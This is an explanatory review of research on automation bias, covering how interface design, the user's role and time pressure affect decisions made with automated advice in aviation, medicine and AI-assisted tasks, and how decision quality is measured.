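# How interface design and the user's role affect the quality of decisions made with automated advice

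## Decision aids, their users and the errors they share

A decision aid is a system that gives a person information, a warning or a recommendation but leaves the final decision to them. Examples include cockpit alerts, programs that print a provisional reading of an electrocardiogram (ECG, the trace of the heart's electrical activity), and AI systems that mark suspicious areas on a mammogram. Research on how people work with such systems began in aviation and later spread to medicine. In most studies, people decide better with an aid than without one. However, they also make some mistakes they would not have made alone, and much of the research is about when and why this happens.

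In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) describe an experiment with a simulated engine fire, taken from a 1992 paper by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues. An automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. The cockpit indicators contradicted the checklist, and the pilots had the authority to ignore it, but three quarters of them followed it. With a traditional checklist, a quarter of the pilots made the same mistake. Since some pilots would have picked the wrong engine anyway, only the excess over a quarter can count as an effect of the automation.

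Decision quality is how good the final decision is, judged against the correct answer or by its consequences, and is separate from what users like. Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, describes an experiment by Sowan (2006) in which nurses preferred computer-generated drug orders to handwritten ones, yet missed medication errors on 38 of 72 occasions with the computer-generated orders and on 29 of 72 with the handwritten ones. The difference is too small to prove that the computer-generated orders were worse, but the result is still a reason not to treat satisfaction as a sign of good decisions.

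A user's role consists of the tasks they must do, the decisions they may make, what they are accountable for and their expertise. A trainee and a senior radiologist can look at the same screen in different roles. Context of use means the conditions they work in, such as the time available, the workload, interruptions and the other evidence they can consult.

### Following, missing and rejecting

Automation bias is using a decision aid's output as a substitute for looking for and weighing the evidence. It leads to two kinds of error, which the psychologist Linda Skitka defined during a four-year research programme with Mosier and set out in *Automation*, her final report to NASA. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not point it out. For example, an aircraft drifts off its altitude, no alert sounds, and the pilot does not notice that the altimeter disagrees with the flight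 plan. A commission error is following wrong advice despite other available evidence against it, as the pilots who shut down the healthy engine did.

Following wrong automated advice counts as automation bias only if available evidence contradicted the advice, as when a pilot follows a wrong navigation instruction while the instruments show a discrepancy. Jovchevski and colleagues narrow the term further by excluding errors by operators who had too much work to be reasonably expected to check. That restriction makes sense for assigning blame, which is their concern. It is less useful for studying decision quality, because the decision is just as wrong whatever the workload, and a designer or manager could reduce an impossible workload.

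Overreliance is the wider term for accepting wrong advice, whether or not anything contradicted it. Its opposite, underreliance, is rejecting right advice. Underreliance is also discussed as "disuse" or "algorithm aversion", and it can be more common than overreliance. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point with members of the general public, on rounds easy enough for participants to confirm the correct answer by eye. The public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected right advice significantly more often than they accepted wrong advice. The cadets were harder to mislead, but they do not seem to have been more willing to take good advice. The experiment could not measure omission errors, so it covers only part of automation bias, but it is a good reason to distrust any remedy that makes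 users more suspicious of all advice.

### Why people stop checking

Mosier and Skitka explain automation bias as a mental shortcut. In their 1998 definition, the user treats automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They argue that people avoid mental work where they can. Cross-checking an aid against the instruments takes effort and, since the aid is usually right, usually changes nothing. So the user comes to take the recommendation as the answer, and the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong. On this account, an available cue and the effort of checking are enough to produce the bias, even if the user doesn't believe that the machine is cleverer than a human.

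Skitka saw two possible explanations for commission errors. People might act before looking at the other evidence, which she called a "short-circuited analysis", or they might look at it and discount it in favour of the computer. Jovchevski and colleagues call failing to consult the evidence weak automation bias, and following the aid despite knowing of contrary evidence strong automation bias. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* recounts an incident that seems to contain one error of each sort. A member of the pharmacy staff accepted diltiazem, a heart drug, in the order-entry system instead of Dilantin, an epilepsy drug with a similar name. Later a nurse noticed that the display on the dispensing cabinet disagreed with a handwritten entry in the patient's medication record, but trusted the display.

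The distinction affects what a designer should do. Making evidence easier to reach may help a user who never looks at it, but the nurse had already looked and needed a reason to doubt the cabinet.

A second account explains these errors mainly by attention. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed research on automation bias and on complacency, which is insufficient monitoring of an automated system. Complacency appears when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. The operator attends to the manual tasks instead of the raw data behind the automated one, and so misses the signs if the aid fails. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that automation bias depends on similar attentional processes. They found both phenomena in novices and experts, and concluded that simple practice does not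 overcome complacency and that training or instructions do not prevent automation bias.

It is unclear how far the shortcut and attention accounts compete. Divided attention cannot be the whole explanation for automation bias, because the bias also occurs when the user has only one task. A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Jovchevski and colleagues cite, found it in single tasks such as ECG interpretation and cancer detection on radiological images. But Parasuraman and Manzey tied only complacency firmly to multiple tasks, and a person with a single task can still look at the aid's output and neglect the image beneath it. Both accounts can be true of the same error, since the shortcut account describes what the user substitutes for a search for evidence and the attention account describes where the user looks.

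There is more disagreement about trust. Parasuraman and Manzey attributed complacency and bias to overtrust, or more trust in an aid than its reliability warrants. But a 2000 paper by Skitka and colleagues found only a weak relation between commission errors and the belief that computers decide better than people, whereas her earlier work had found a strong one. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, this is probably because participants in the earlier work had all the relevant data in front of them, so their beliefs about the computer determined whether they followed it. When the data take effort to find, vigilance matters more, because many users never get as far as comparing the data with the computer's advice.

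### The Goddard review and the 26% figure

The most cited numbers on automation bias come from a systematic review by the health-informatics researcher Kate Goddard. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt published it as a journal article, *Automation bias* (2011), which many papers date to 2012, the year of the printed issue. Goddard's 2012 doctoral thesis gives the details. The search returned 13,821 papers. After screening titles and abstracts, the reviewers had 467 left. They marked 119 of these for full reading and kept 74, most of which came from healthcare and aviation.

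A widely cited result is that wrong advice raises the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. PSQH, for instance, credits it to a 2014 paper by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, but the calculation and the counts behind it are in the third chapter of Goddard's thesis. The figure is based on four healthcare studies, not all 74.

Those four studies compared people who had a computer's output that was wrong or failed to reveal an error with people who worked without it. People with the output made the corresponding error on 231 of 427 occasions (54%), compared with 172 of 407 (42%) for people without it. Pooling the studies by weight gives a risk ratio of 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44). The 26% is therefore a relative increase, and the absolute increase is about 12 errors per hundred occasions. The rate was already high without the output because the cases were hard enough to mislead many people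 unaided.

Three of the four studies in the pooled analysis concerned ECGs, and they carry 87% of its weight. In one of them, Southern (2009), 17 of 56 resident doctors who saw a wrong computer reading recommended urgent revascularization (reopening the heart's blocked arteries), compared with 5 of 49 who saw no reading. The fourth study, the experiment with the nurses, compared two formats of drug order, so it doesn't fit a question about advice well. Goddard called the analysis "small" and "indicative", which seems right. It is decent evidence that wrong ECG readings mislead doctors, but the size of the effect can't be assumed to be the same at a border post or with a chat assistant.

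The review's other well-known figure, 6% to 11%, is the rate of negative consultations, in which a user changes a correct first answer to a wrong one after wrong advice. Goddard regarded this as the clearest measure of automation bias because it excludes users who were wrong from the start. The figure comes from four studies, none of which had a control group for it. They calculated the rate over all cases, including those in which the aid was right, so it depends heavily on how often the aid errs. The losses also have to be weighed against the gains. In Friedman (1999), one of the four studies, 6% of cases went from right to wrong and 12% from wrong to right.

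A recent experiment found a similar rate of harmful changes, but a worse balance between harmful and helpful ones. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, once unaided and once with AI advice. Of 560 assisted estimates, 38 (about 7%) moved from the correct side of a 25% threshold to the wrong side, and 29 moved the other way.

Goddard also collected the factors that made automation bias more or less likely. Most factors have evidence from only a few experiments, and nearly all have at least one conflicting finding.

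| Where the influence lies | What studies in the review found | Contrary or qualifying findings |
|---|---|---|
| User | Bias is commoner with little task experience, high trust in the aid and low confidence in one's own judgement | Experienced users err too; in one study, familiarity with an aid reduced monitoring |
| Aid and interface | Users follow wrong advice more often when it is prominent on the screen; confidence levels updated with each piece of advice, and information in place of recommendations, reduce the bias | In one study of complacency, placing the monitoring task at the centre of the screen made no difference |
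| Environment | Workload, complex tasks and time pressure push users towards the aid | In one study, harder trials led participants to inspect the data more closely |
| Introduction at work | Training and accountability for decisions reduce the bias | One study found no effect of training; in another, imposed accountability did nothing, though people who felt accountable made fewer errors |

This works better as a list of candidates than as a ranking, because few of the studies set out to measure the effect of wrong advice. Goddard also noted that they rarely stated how accurate the aid was.

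### Why interface, role and pressure belong together

The influences in the table interact. Goddard interprets an experiment by Sarter (2001) as showing that displays that tell the user what to do are prone to overuse when time is short, because they cut out a step in the decision. Skitka's findings on trust likewise depend on how easily the user can reach the other evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

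The user's role can also change the result of an interface experiment. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) looked at experiments with AI systems that explain their output, and found automation bias in nine and none in four. Five of the nine had recruited paid online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four without the bias had experts doing tasks from their own field, and three more studies with experts on realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of it than the rest. The survey attributes the bias to participants with no incentive failing to review the advice properly. That is plausible but hard to confirm from such a comparison, because the experts and the online workers differed in knowledge and task as well as motivation. A single experiment would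 have to vary both the role and the interface to separate those causes.

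## How decision quality is measured and when checking pays

How an experimenter scores decisions partly determines whether a new screen or a new division of work seems to improve them. Two popular scores are the share of advice that users accept and the trust they report in the aid. Both are easy to collect, but neither measures decision quality. Suppose an aid answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right, and two people each accept 80 of its answers, an acceptance rate of 80%. One accepts the 80 right answers and rejects the 20 wrong ones, and so makes no mistakes. The other accepts 60 right answers and all 20 wrong ones, and so makes 40 mistakes.

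Trust ratings can mislead too, as the first study in Skitka's NASA report shows. The study also illustrates the better measures, because it has a group without the aid and separate scores for when the aid failed.

### Skitka's flight experiment

Skitka put 80 students in a simple flight simulator and gave half of them a computerised aid. Over eight flights of 8 minutes 20 seconds each, the students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also watched a map and gauges for 100 events that called for a button press, such as a gauge entering its red zone. The aid announced these events on the screen, with an instruction on what to press. It failed on 12 of them. On six it announced nothing, and on the other six it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Skitka told the students who had the aid that it could be wrong but the gauges and map could not.

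These students underestimated how reliable the aid was. On average they thought it announced 81% of events and gave the right instruction 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94% for both. Yet they followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, so their ratings alone would have understated how much they relied on the aid.

Students who believed that the aid made them more accurate also made more errors when it failed. The correlation was 0.44 for omission errors and 0.59 for commission errors. These students may still have done well overall, because the correlations cover only the 12 events in which the aid failed, and relying on it was a good policy for the other 88.

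To find out whether an aid improves decisions, an experimenter needs the accuracy of the person alone, the aid alone and both together. It also helps to split each score by whether the aid was right. Subtracting Skitka's averages for the ordinary events from her overall averages gives the scores on the failures:

| Correct responses | 88 ordinary events | 12 aid failures | All 100 events |
|---|---|---|---|
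| Students without the aid | 71.85 | 11.83 | 83.68 |
| Aid alone, if it had pressed the buttons itself | 88 | 0 | 88 |
| Students with the aid | 83.03 | 5.64 | 88.67 |

With the aid, students gave about 11.2 more correct responses on ordinary events and about 6.2 fewer on events where the aid failed, a net gain of about 5. But they barely outscored the aid alone. They responded correctly to 5.64 of its 12 failures and made almost as many errors on ordinary events where its instruction was right. Since the gauges and map were always accurate, a student who checked everything in time could have scored 100.

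The choice of comparison can reverse the conclusion. In the abstract of the journal version, *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) wrote that participants without the aid "out-performed" the others. Those participants did better on the events where the aid failed, but not across all 100 events.

Skitka's report also wrongly puts the aided students' accuracy at 65% in its discussion of the six events that the aid did not flag. They missed an average of 2.44 of the six, which is 59% accuracy. The average is the figure to use because only it agrees with the totals in the table. Aviation Today's account of the published study also reports that they missed 41% of these events. It gives 65% as the rate at which they followed wrong instructions, which is probably where the 65% in the discussion came from.

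### The break-even failure rate

An overall accuracy score depends on how often the aid is wrong, which the experimenter usually chooses. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which the suggested rating was wrong on 12 of the 40 test images. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. A reader can use these two figures, but not a single overall percentage, to estimate accuracy with a system that is wrong on 3% of images instead of 30%, if the radiologists behaved the same way.

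The same reasoning gives the point at which Skitka's aid would have stopped helping. Per event, the gain and the loss were:

- gain on an ordinary event: (83.03 − 71.85) / 88 = 0.127
- loss on a failure: (11.83 − 5.64) / 12 = 0.516

If the aid fails on a share f of events, the gain is (1 − f) × 0.127 and the loss is f × 0.516. These are equal when f = 0.127 / (0.127 + 0.516) = 0.198, so the aid helps if it fails on fewer than about 20% of events. In the experiment it failed on 12%.

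This calculation slightly favors the students without the aid. The totals add up only if all of them scored six out of six on the wrong-instruction events, which was almost guaranteed because they had no instruction to follow. On the silent failures, Skitka counted any response as a success, while ordinary events required the correct response. If the unaided students had handled the failures only as well as ordinary events (82%), the break-even point would be about 27%.

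A bigger problem is that the calculation holds behaviour fixed. People who saw an aid fail on every fifth event would probably rely on it less, which would reduce both the gain and the loss.

In *Separation Management*, written for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) combined 12 studies of imperfect automation and estimated that aids begin to help at 65% accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 72%. Skitka's aid needed about 80% accuracy to break even, which is above the whole interval.

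*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake videos and predicting rearrest. The differences it reports imply that AI advice raised people's accuracy by about 5.5 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by about 5.3 when it was wrong. At those rates, advice would stop helping only if it were wrong about half the time. These users mostly stuck to their own answers, so the advice had little effect on their accuracy, whether it was right or wrong.

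The accuracy of a warning system is hard to measure because someone has to decide how to count the times it correctly gives no warning. Rein and colleagues wanted to know whether a program that predicts conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough to show to more air traffic controllers. The program scored above their interval when they counted a large set of cases where it correctly gave no warning, and below the interval when they counted none.

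### Recording the user's first answer

An experimenter can calculate all the scores so far by comparing separate groups. If users also answer before they see the advice, the experimenter can find out how the advice changed their answers.

The simplest measure is Goddard's negative-consultation rate, which is how often people change a right answer to a wrong one after seeing advice. In Berger and colleagues' data, people started with the right answer and then received wrong advice in about 13% of cases, and they gave up their answer in 20% of those. The rate is therefore 20% if the denominator is only the cases where such a change could occur, or 2.6% if it is all cases. The second figure is the one to compare with the 6% to 11% in Goddard's review.

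For numerical estimates, researchers often use the weight of advice. *Stuck on Suggestions*, the experiment with estimates of tumour cells, gives the usual formula as background to its own analysis:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 20% tumour cells and the aid's estimate is 40%. If the pathologist settles on 30%, the weight of advice is 10/20, or 0.5. It would be 0 if the pathologist ignored the advice and 1 if they adopted it in full.

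The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is zero, so cases in which user and aid agree exactly drop out of the analysis. The result is −0.5 if the pathologist moves away from the advice, to 10%, and 1.5 if the pathologist overshoots it, to 50%. Researchers often clip negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1, which hides whether someone reacted against the advice or went beyond it.

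A variant avoids values outside that range by dividing the size of the user's move by the sum of that move and the remaining distance to the advice. But it ignores the direction of the move. In the example, a pathologist who moves away from the advice, from 20% to 10%, scores 10 / (10 + 30) = 0.25, the same as one who moves toward it, from 20% to 25%, and scores 5 / (5 + 15) = 0.25.

Weight of advice measures how far users move toward the advice, but not whether moving improved their decisions. If the advice is independent of the user's estimate and about equally accurate, moving halfway is sensible. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites research showing that people in advice experiments typically move about 30% of the way, and another study in which general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI moved 54%. These two figures don't show which group made better decisions.

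### Sensitivity and criterion

Someone who accepts little wrong advice may be good at spotting it or may just reject most advice. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people pick out signals from noise, separates these two possibilities. Berger and colleagues treat right advice as the signal, so the hit rate is the share of right advice that users accept, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong advice they accept. Both rates cover only cases where the user and the AI disagree.

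The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. The two measures are:

- sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)
- criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A sensitivity of 0 means users accept wrong advice as readily as right advice. A positive criterion means they lean towards rejecting advice, and a negative criterion means they lean towards accepting it.

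Across the ten datasets, people accepted an average of 34% of the right advice they disagreed with and 20% of the wrong advice. Those rates give a sensitivity of about 0.43 and a criterion of about +0.63, so these users were poor at telling good advice from bad and reluctant to take either. The figures are rough because in four of the datasets different people worked with and without advice, so Berger and colleagues had to infer who had changed their mind.

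This reluctance led to fewer correct decisions. In every 100 cases, there were about 21 in which the AI was right and the person wrong, and 13 in which the person was right and the AI wrong. Always following the AI would have settled 21 of these disagreements correctly, but at their average rates of accepting and rejecting advice, people settled only 17 to 18 correctly. Users rejected 80% of wrong advice, and that figure alone might have suggested that they were doing well.

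Signal detection theory can also describe the decision itself, treating the thing to be detected, such as a tumour or a threat, as the signal. Researchers can then measure sensitivity (d′) for the person, the aid and the two together, and calculate how good the combination could have been. If the person's and the aid's errors are independent, the best possible joint sensitivity is the square root of d′(person)² + d′(aid)².

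For instance, an unbiased person who is right 77% of the time has a sensitivity of 1.5, and an unbiased aid that is right 93% of the time has a sensitivity of 2.95. Ideally combining their judgments would give a sensitivity of 3.31, or about 95% correct. If the person settled every disagreement by tossing a coin, the pair would have a sensitivity of 2.09, or about 85% correct, which is worse than the aid alone.

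*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) compared people's performance with such predictions. Participants judged whether images made of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange, with or without an aid that was right 93% of the time. Of seven models of how a person might combine their own judgement with the aid's, the two least efficient came closest to participants' performance. In both models, the user settles disagreements with the aid at random, either by coin toss or by siding with the aid at a rate that matches its accuracy. Judging coloured dots is very different from medicine, but the task needed no specialist knowledge and the aid was very good, so a lack of expertise or a poor aid can't explain the results.

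### Relying too much, or on the wrong advice

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to judging reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right. Suppose a user has good reason to think that the aid has a 90% chance of being right and that their own answer has a 60% chance. Following the aid is the better decision even when it turns out to be wrong, although the usual definition would call those cases overreliance.

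Their alternative starts with the reliance level, the probability that the user goes with the AI when the two disagree. They then compare the user's average score with three others:

- the baseline, which is the better of always following the AI and always following one's own first answer
- the benchmark, which is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and chooses the more promising of the two answers in each case
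- the constrained benchmark, which is the best score possible for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the real user does

The reliance loss is the gap between the benchmark and the constrained benchmark, and it comes from following the AI too often or too seldom. The discrimination loss is the gap between the constrained benchmark and the user's score, and it comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the distance from baseline to benchmark, which is the most an ideal user could gain from having both answers.

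Suppose a user and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases, the AI is right in 60 of them, and the evidence is good enough for an ideal user to get all 100 right. The baseline is 60 correct decisions.

One user follows the AI 60 times, as often as the ideal user would, but only 40 of those answers are right. This user scores 60 by accepting 40 right answers and rejecting 20 wrong ones. The reliance loss is zero and the discrimination loss is 40/40, so the user does no better than by following the AI every time.

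A second user follows the AI 80 times, and 55 of those answers are right. This user also rejects 15 wrong answers, which brings the score to 70. The best possible score for someone who follows the AI 80 times is 80, so the reliance loss is 20/40 and the discrimination loss is 10/40. This user relies on the AI too much but still makes better decisions than the first user, whose acceptance rate was perfect.

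Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school admission questions with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. They followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this hurt their performance very little. Nearly all the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions, so telling these users to trust the AI less would not have addressed the main problem.

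In a second experiment, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right about half the time on their own, and the AI was right 87% of the time, so even an ideal user could hardly have done better than always following the AI. An experiment like that can't show much about how well people combine their own judgement with an AI's.

The third, by Fogliato and colleagues, asked people to predict rearrests and showed them the AI's prediction either from the start or after they had made their own. Accuracy was similar in both groups, but those who predicted first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss.

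The method assumes that the user picks one of two answers, so it does not suit numerical estimates, where people can choose a value between their own and the AI's. It also doesn't distinguish between users misjudging the AI and misjudging their own ability. The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different, as with written reviews. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues treated the ideal user as knowing what would turn out to be right in each case, which makes the benchmark too high. They report that their conclusions held under a more cautious estimate.

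If discrimination is the main problem, the most accurate aid isn't always the most useful. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reaches this conclusion with a mathematical model of an AI that reports its confidence. A less accurate AI can lead to better decisions if its confidence more reliably separates its right answers from its wrong ones, because the user then knows when to follow it.

### When checking pays

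Without a reliable signal of that kind, users have to check the advice themselves, and checking takes time. A simple model shows when it is worth it. Let p be the probability, as the user sees it, that the aid is right. Let d be the chance that a check exposes an error if there is one, L the loss from accepting a wrong answer, and c the verification cost, in the same units as L. Checking pays when:

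(1 − p) × d × L > c

Suppose, for illustration, that p = 0.9, d = 0.6 and L = 100. A check is then worth 0.1 × 0.6 × 100 = 6, so the user should check if it costs less than 6. If p rises to 0.95, the aid makes half as many errors and a check is worth only 3, so a user who was right to check before may now be right to stop.

The interface affects three of the four quantities. Putting the evidence next to the advice lowers c, showing it in a form that makes errors visible raises d, and displaying the aid's confidence changes p from case to case. The user's role affects d through expertise and L through what the user is held accountable for. A clerk who suffers no consequences from a wrong decision may act as if L were close to zero, however much the decision harms the person it is about. Pressure raises c because checking takes time from other tasks, and it lowers d when users check too quickly.

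The model can explain the omission errors in Skitka's experiment. A gauge that entered its red zone returned to normal after ten seconds, so to be sure of catching every event, a student had to check at least every ten seconds, or about 400 times over the eight flights. Those checks would have found more than 70 gauge events without the aid, but only the four it had not announced with the aid. Each check was worth roughly a twentieth as much with the aid, so it is not surprising that the students checked less.

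But the students with the aid don't seem to have used the effort it saved them. They were not significantly better at the joystick task, and they reported trying just as hard as the others.

The model fits the commission errors less well. The students thought that about 18% of the aid's instructions were wrong, three times the true rate, and they knew that the gauges were infallible. By their own estimates, checking the gauges was well worth the effort, yet they followed about two thirds of the wrong instructions. Perhaps an error in a simulator mattered little to students who were there for course credit. Or perhaps they looked at the gauges and followed the aid anyway, like the nurse who saw that the dispensing cabinet conflicted with the patient's record.

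People who look at the evidence and still miss the error are the main difficulty for the model. Their d is low, so making the evidence quicker to reach lowers c but doesn't help them much. They may also not know that their d is low, and then they will spend time on checks that only reassure them. An experimenter who records only whether users opened the evidence will count these checks as successful.

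The formula also leaves out the harm done when someone checks correct advice and wrongly rejects it. Suppose this happens in 5% of checks of correct advice and causes a loss of 100, the same as accepting a wrong answer. At p = 0.9 the expected harm is 0.9 × 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, which reduces the benefit of checking from 6 to 1.5. At p = 0.95 the harm is 4.75 and the benefit is 3, so checking makes decisions worse even if it takes no time or effort.

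## What the display shows: evidence, recommendations and confidence

How easily a user can check an aid depends partly on how much of the work the aid has done. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided that work into four stages: gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An aid can take over one stage or several, and do more or less of the work in each. For example, an alarm that names the fault does more of the interpreting than one that only signals a problem.

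*Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes a planned system for flying in icy conditions that covers all four stages.

| Stage | What the icing system does | What the pilot still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Sensors detect ice, and a strip across the display draws the pilot's attention | What the signs mean, and whether the sensors have missed any ice |
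| Interpreting it | A status display shows where the ice is | Whether the aircraft's behaviour fits ice in that place |
| Choosing an action | A command display recommends a response | Which condition the response is for, and whether the aircraft has it |
| Carrying it out | The flight controls prevent manoeuvres that ice has made dangerous | Whether the new limits fit the aircraft's real condition |

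Advice at the later stages leaves the pilot less to decide but takes more steps to check properly. If the display reports ice on the tailplane (the small horizontal wing at the tail), the pilot can check whether the aircraft is behaving as it would with ice there. If the display shows only a recommended response, the pilot must first work out which condition would call for it.

Pilots also have little evidence of their own to check the aid's diagnosis against. Bragg and colleagues surveyed pilots at nine regional airlines, and 93% of the 386 who replied said they detected ice mainly by looking for it. But pilots can't always see the tailplane, especially at night, and they have to suspect ice before they look. So a pilot who checks the diagnosis may still miss an error.

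### Status displays and command displays

A status display shows the situation and leaves the user to choose an action, while a command display shows what to do. In 1990, Crocoll and Coury compared the two kinds of information in an experiment with a single task. When the aid was working properly, participants tended to do better the more it did for them (a rank correlation of 0.71, on a scale from −1 to 1). That figure doesn't cover cases where the aid was wrong.

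Sarter and Schroeder tested both situations in an experiment published in 2001. They had 27 commercial pilots each fly 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator. Ice formed on the wings in eight approaches, on the tailplane in eight and not at all in four. The location matters because a pilot usually recovers from a wing stall by lowering the nose and from a tailplane stall by raising it.

Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed the recommended response. The information was right 70% of the time. The simulator also reproduced symptoms of icing, such as shaking in the airframe or controls, so pilots could notice when a display was wrong. Sarter and Schroeder also varied how familiar the icing condition was, when the ice began to form and whether the autopilot was on.

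Both displays helped when they were right, and both left pilots worse off than having no aid when they were wrong. Bragg and colleagues report how often pilots stalled, without separating the two displays:

- no display: 30%
- display with accurate information: 18%
- display with inaccurate information: 89%

If these rates held for the 70% of cases in which the information was right and the 30% in which it was wrong, pilots with a display would have stalled about 39% of the time, more often than pilots without one. At these rates, a display would reduce stalls only if it were wrong less than about 17% of the time. That threshold is close to the 20% error rate at which Skitka's aid would have stopped helping, although the task and participants were quite different.

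Wrong information harmed the pilots' performance most when it came as a command and when the icing condition was unfamiliar. According to *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), the pilots did worse mainly because they followed the aid even though what they could feel contradicted it, so these were commission errors in the strict sense.

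The most likely reason wrong commands do more harm than wrong status information is that a command lets the pilot act without thinking about where the ice is. A pilot using a status display has to work out a response from the ice's location, and may notice while doing so that the location doesn't fit the shaking. Skipping that step saves time when the command is right, but removes a chance to catch the error when it is wrong.

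Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Perfect reliability is a stricter condition than it needs to be. Let g be the advantage of a command display over a status display when the aid is right, l its extra cost when the aid is wrong, and f the share of cases in which the aid is wrong. The command display is better when:

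(1 − f) × g > f × l

If a wrong command does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the command display is better when the aid is wrong less than 20% of the time.

Choosing a status display means giving up the advantage g, which seems to have been real in this experiment. A later meta-analysis reports a rank correlation of 1 for the experiment between how much the display did and how well the pilots performed with accurate information, meaning they performed better with the command display than with the status display. The loss is greatest when a pilot has only seconds to respond. Bragg and colleagues, who include Sarter, therefore suggest command displays for urgent problems such as a stall, even at the risk of some wrong actions. They suggest status displays when a wrong action would have very severe consequences or when the pilot has more time. These suggestions can conflict,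 because a pilot in a stall has no time to spare and could also crash by choosing the wrong recovery.

### Do wrong recommendations always cost more?

Rovira and colleagues (2007) found a similar pattern in a military-style command and control task. They compared an aid that only organised information with aids that gave three levels of help with the decision itself. All the aids improved performance when they were accurate, but when they were wrong, people made less accurate decisions than they did without an aid. The drop was largest when the aid recommended one specific decision as the best.

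Manzey and colleagues did not find this difference. They trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system in a space capsule and then divided them into four groups of 14. One group had no aid. Another had an aid that diagnosed faults, a third had one that also recommended what to do, and the fourth had one that also carried out the recommendation once the student approved. All three aids diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong.

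The wrong diagnosis misled six of the 14 students whose aid only diagnosed, seven of the 14 whose aid also recommended actions, and five of the 14 whose aid also carried them out. Only one of the 14 students without an aid got the same fault wrong. With groups this small and only one failure per student, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between the aids. But the results don't point in the expected direction, since the aid that did the most misled the fewest students.

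A possible explanation is that all three aids displayed the diagnosis, which was the part that was wrong, so every student could compare it with the same readings. Bragg and colleagues write that pilots with the command display in the icing experiment saw the response but not the location of the ice. Manzey and colleagues write that the display gave both. The first description is probably right because Sarter is one of its authors. If so, recommendations may do little extra harm unless they replace the diagnosis. Testing this would require comparing commands with and without the diagnosis.

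The students' results also differ on the drawbacks of a status display. With either the diagnosing or the recommending aid, students took about 28 seconds to identify a fault, compared with 21 seconds with the aid that carried out the actions. The oxygen level stayed out of range for about 143 seconds with the diagnosing aid, 138 with the recommending aid and 103 with the aid that carried out the actions. In this task, recommendations saved very little time, and most of the gain came from having the aid carry out the actions.

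Handing over the work also had drawbacks. To tell apart two possible causes of the hardest faults, students had to look at two readings and then operate the controls. Students whose aid did everything usually looked at the readings but tended to skip operating the controls. When Manzey and colleagues took the aids away at the end, these students controlled the oxygen slightly worse than they had at the start, while the other two aided groups had improved.

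The broadest test is a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. An aid has a higher degree of automation if it takes over later stages or does more within a stage. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers used the statistically significant differences in each experiment to rank its conditions, then averaged the rank correlations.

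More automation correlated with better performance when the aid worked (0.51, from 16 experiments) and with worse performance after it broke down and people had to do the task themselves (−0.34, from nine). The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall farther. The correlations were stronger, at 0.68 and −0.90, in the six experiments that compared help with interpreting information to help with choosing or carrying out an action. The researchers concluded that the important boundary is between interpreting information and choosing an action.

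The −0.90 is weaker evidence for that boundary than it appears. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after the aid broke down, and both were by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch. One was the life-support experiment, in which performance declined only among students whose aid had carried out the actions. Students who lost the aid that recommended actions did well, even though that aid was already past the supposed boundary. So in that experiment, the boundary was between choosing an action and carrying it out.

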